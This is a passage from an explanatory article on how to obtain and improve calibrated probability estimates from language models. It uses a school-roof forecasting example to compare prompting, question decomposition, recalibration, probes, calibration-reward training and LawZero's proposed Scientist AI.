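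One can also ask for several possible answers in a single reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 on science exam questions in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The ECE of the model's top guess fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. The model's stated probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better, so listing alternatives mainly reduced overconfidence. This method may not carry over to credences about the world, since asking for several weighted estimates made some answers worse in Jhang's experiments.

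If the number comes mostly from the prompt, the head teacher should worry more about how she words her description than about repeating the question. She should leave out her own opinion and any percentage she has heard, and start a new conversation each time. She can also delete a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the tiles, and see whether the number changes. Each check requires another round of questions, and if she deletes too much she will lose real evidence.

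### Splitting the question

Whether the builder finishes on time depends heavily on whether there is asbestos in the old roof. An unobserved factor like this is called a *latent variable*. In separate conversations, the model gives a 20% chance of asbestos, a 15% chance of finishing on time if there is some, and an 80% chance if there is none. Together these imply

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.67.

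This takes three extra questions, or more if she repeats each one, but she can then see what the estimate depends on. With a 10% chance of asbestos the result would be 73.5%, and with a 30% chance it would be 60.5%. She would therefore learn more from a survey of the old roof than from any number of further prompts.

The direct answer was 73% and the split answer is 67%, a residual of 0.30 in log-odds. Only one of the seven models Potash tested had a larger mean residual. Large residuals tended to go with large errors, so she should trust this estimate less than one where the two answers agree. She still doesn't know which answer is off, because the model may have failed to account for asbestos when she asked directly, or it may overestimate the risk from asbestos when a question mentions it. Since she has no reason to prefer either answer, she can average their log-odds, 1.01 and 0.71, which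 gives 0.86, or a probability of 70%.

Averaging the two figures is only a compromise. When Paleka and colleagues forced related forecasts to agree, accuracy did not reliably improve.

With more than two or three latent variables, splitting by hand becomes tedious. The model can write a probabilistic program instead, as Llama did for tug-of-war. A program for the roof might sample whether there is asbestos, how many working days are wet and when the tiles arrive, then add up the delays. All its answers would come from one distribution, so the head teacher could also ask about 8 September or a wet July without collecting new guesses.

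The drawback is that somebody has to check the code. If the program leaves out a cause, such as the builder's other contract, its answers will be consistent with each other but will all be too optimistic. The model also still supplies the 20% for asbestos, and fewer people will question that figure in a line of code. Checking such figures requires comparing the program's estimates with outcomes.

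### Correcting the number with resolved cases

Suppose the local authority has put 200 past building projects through the same steps, using only what people knew when each project began. The estimate was between 65% and 75% for 40 of them, and the builder finished on time in 22 of those (55%). The head teacher therefore lowers the final estimate from 70% to 55%. With only 40 cases, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

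Recalibration like this doesn't require access to the network, and it works whatever the source of the number. It can also correct errors that repetition doesn't remove, including the Sampler's bias. Fitting a curve to all 200 cases would use the data better than a single bin does, but it requires assuming the curve's shape.

Tian and colleagues fitted one number, an exponent applied to every confidence before rescaling. This cut the ECE of GPT-3.5's single guesses from 0.234 to 0.084 on the science questions. On trivia questions, where the confidences were already fairly well calibrated, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.068 to 0.076. They also had models choose from a list of expressions such as "Likely". They converted each expression to a probability first by using values from a survey of people, then by using the model's own accuracy when it chose that expression. For GPT-4 on questions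 about common misconceptions, the ECE was 0.241 with the first method and 0.082 with the second.

What recalibration can't do is add discrimination. It also depends on records, which for rare events the local authority will not have.

### How forecasting systems now compare with people

Forecasting tournaments test whole systems, in which a developer's code gathers information, questions one or more models and combines the answers. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that when everyone uses frontier models, this code makes a much larger difference. Developers choose their own methods, so we can't tell from a survey which part of the code improved the forecasts.

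The best systems are now close to professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The organisers of a different benchmark reached a similar verdict, which they put in the title of their report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.)

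Wilson's results also show an exception to the usual advice to average as many opinions as possible. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of ten, finishing 12.08 points behind the professionals.

### Reading the estimate from inside the network

A developer with access to the weights can use a probe instead of the model's written number. Probes on forecasting models have given better calibrated estimates than the models' own numbers, but Damani and colleagues had less success with a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained to answer questions about sets of paragraphs. Their probe had a decent ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.233 from always stating the model's accuracy of 63%.

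They also trained a second full-size model to judge the first one's answers. This worked better (an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66) but required training and running two large models. On six other sets of questions, the ECE rose to 0.38 for the probe and 0.24 for the second model. Much of what both had learned about uncertainty on one kind of question did not transfer to others.

Developers have other reasons to want to read a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work with near-term safety uses, including monitors that inspect this activity. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The tools target unwanted behaviour and hidden reasoning rather than probabilities,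 but the same trend could make it harder to judge a forecast by the reasoning written beneath it.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train the model to write a better calibrated number. Damani and colleagues summarise two early studies whose methods later work followed. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models label an answer "true" or "false" and used the probability of the label as the confidence. In the same year Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words or numbers, using its measured accuracy as the target. Tian and colleagues then found that several chat models, without special training, stated confidence that was better calibrated than estimates made by sampling their answers.

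Later work has superseded much of this. Kadavath's method relied on token probabilities, and instruction training generally makes their calibration worse, as Tian and colleagues confirmed in Llama 2 70B. The advantage they found for stated confidence does not always hold, since Kim and Kang reversed it by changing the prompt. Tian and colleagues also found that written reasoning did not improve stated confidence, but it helped a great deal in the reasoning model that Podolak and Verma tested. Lin and colleagues used average accuracy as a target, but developers now more often reward the model based on whether each answer is correct.

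These rewards use proper scoring rules. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model reports 0.7, its expected Brier loss is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If it reports 0.9, the expected loss is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

If a model reports *q* when the true chance is *p*, its expected squared-error penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The model can't avoid the first term once it has chosen an answer, and the second term is zero only if it reports *p*. Training on this penalty can therefore push a model towards true frequencies even though nobody knows the true chance for any single question.

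If this loss were used alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this by adding one point for a right answer. A calibrated model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, which is 0.49 when *p* is 0.7 and 0 when the answer is certainly wrong. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability.

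The logarithmic score, another proper rule, doesn't work in this arrangement because its penalties have no upper limit. With the same one-point bonus, an answer with an even chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues call their method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question properly required two particular paragraphs, and they had removed one of these from a third of the examples and both from another third.

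*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second number, the model's confidence in its reasoning. The model loses extra points for being confident in its reasoning when the answer is wrong, and loses points when the answer is right but its two confidences differ. The table compares these methods with ordinary training that rewards only correctness. "Familiar" questions resemble the training data, which was HotpotQA in the first two rows and mathematics in the others.

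| Model and reward | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Brier score, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only (Lee and Lee) | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
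| Qwen3-8B, RLCR (Lee and Lee) | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC (Lee and Lee) | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Training with calibration rewards gives better-calibrated estimates than training on correctness alone, which leaves models badly overconfident. Prompting does not replace this training. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model, which was trained with calibration rewards, reached 0.09 even without writing an analysis.

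Results are much worse on unfamiliar questions. Qwen3-8B with RLCR has a Brier score of 0.26 on them, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 51% for everything. The RLCR model of Damani and colleagues also loses coherence. When it gave several different answers to one HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1, but on other datasets the total often exceeded 1.

Some of RL-ARC's advantage may come from a general push towards lower confidence, because its extra penalty isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose both parts of the penalty have a weight of 1, and the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right. If the model states an answer confidence *c*, the expected penalty is smallest when its reasoning confidence is *pc*, and that minimum is *p*(1 − *p*)*c*². Adding this to the Brier loss lowers the best answer confidence from *p* to *p*/(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)),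 which is 0.58 for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right. A model that tends to be overconfident on new topics would benefit from this reduction even if it knew no more about them.

In theory, RLCR does not lower accuracy, and it lowered the Qwen models' accuracy only slightly. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 52.1% of the mathematics questions right after RLCR, 56.7% after RL-ARC and 59.5% after training on correctness alone.

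All these methods train a model's confidence in a single answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR by training models to reason about a distribution over answers, which is closer to having a credence.

### Teaching Gemma to state how often it is right

A simpler kind of training shows the model examples of the number it should write. In April 2026 Jon-Paul Cacioli tested this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. He preregistered the study, publishing his plan and stopping rule before he collected the data.

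Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. For each question, the confidence it should learn to state depended on how many of its answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions where Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers.

The attempt failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under Cacioli's own rule, these results were grounds for stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the questions where Gemma should have stated low confidence, so Gemma could match almost every training example by writing 95%.

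In an unplanned exploratory step, Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. It stayed at 0.501 when he shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, so Gemma had learned something from the targets, not just the format. But accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training, and the AUROC on multiple-choice questions from MMLU was only 0.616.

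The new numbers were not calibrated. Gemma wrote 5% or 95% almost every time, because it had answered most of the training questions correctly either ten times or never. The answers it rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those it rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Recalibrating by reading 95% as 77% and 5% as 22% would improve the Brier score on these questions from about 0.206 to 0.175.

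Cacioli describes the method as teaching the model to report its *self-consistency*, the agreement among its own repeated answers. But the training targets count correct answers. If Gemma gives the same wrong answer ten times, it is perfectly consistent, yet its target is 5%. Gemma therefore learned from the answer key to predict its accuracy. Cacioli warns that it may recognise surface features of questions that it always or never gets right, without estimating degrees of uncertainty.

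### LawZero's Scientist AI

The AI safety organisation LawZero proposes to build a system whose main output is probabilities. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a component called the Predictor, which takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

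The training data would separate facts from reports. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts, and nearly everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular source. The truth of the claim is then a latent variable, and the Predictor has to assign it a probability. This addresses the problem that people can write something more or less often than it is true. If a thousand web pages contain the claim that the earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why people wrote it, but it can do that while giving the claim a low probability. Similarly, a user's "I believe it will rain" is only evidence that somebody said so.

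The training objective would reach zero only when every answer equals the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from the system's starting assumptions and its data. A posterior is a single distribution, so a Predictor that reached it would pass every coherence test. A second component, the Explainer, would generate latent statements relevant to a question, and the Predictor would average over them, much as the head teacher did with asbestos. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects in the world, which should remove any incentive to please or steer users.

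So far this is a specification, and no system has been trained to meet it. Bengio and colleagues list what separating facts from reports must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. Exact posteriors take far too much computation, and nothing guarantees that the network's answers will agree with each other unless training reaches the ideal minimum. Bengio and colleagues describe the network's quick, direct answers as potentially incoherent. They use "honest" to mean faithful to the posterior, which can be wrong if the data or the starting assumptions are poor.

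### Calibration without a stored credence

A model can learn good calibration as a mapping from cues to frequencies. Suppose builders finished on time in 80% of past projects whose descriptions contained the word "penalty" and in 50% of the others. A model that writes 80% when the word appears and 50% when it doesn't will be perfectly calibrated on projects like these. Its estimates are useful for planning, but they aren't reports of a credence about any particular project, and the model can produce them without any knowledge of construction.

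HotpotQA allows a shortcut of this kind. Two-thirds of the training examples lacked a paragraph needed for the answer, so a model could do well by checking whether any were missing. Quiz questions without any paragraphs don't offer that cue, which may be one reason why RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other datasets. Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The difference matters when conditions change. If a shortage of roofers makes every project later, the word "penalty" still appears in the same descriptions, and the model still outputs 80%. Mentioning the shortage in its input may not help if no past description mentioned one. A model that represents how building work proceeds would also be wrong without that information, but with it, the model could lower its estimate by inferring that fewer roofers mean longer delays.

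A random sample of held-back cases can't reveal this weakness, because the cues mean the same thing there as in training. A better test is to hold back a whole kind of project, or the most recent year, and check whether the estimates stay calibrated. This leaves out cases that could have improved the correction curve, but it is much closer to the conditions under which people will use the estimates.

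*One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims calibration should state the event, the information available, what counts as a repetition of the case, and what would make the claim invalid. For the roof, the event might be that an inspector has signed off the work by 1 September. The information is what the school knew in March, and the repetitions are the local authority's earlier projects. The 55% stops being valid if the authority changes its prompts, the provider updates the model, or builders face conditions that were absent from the 200 past projects.
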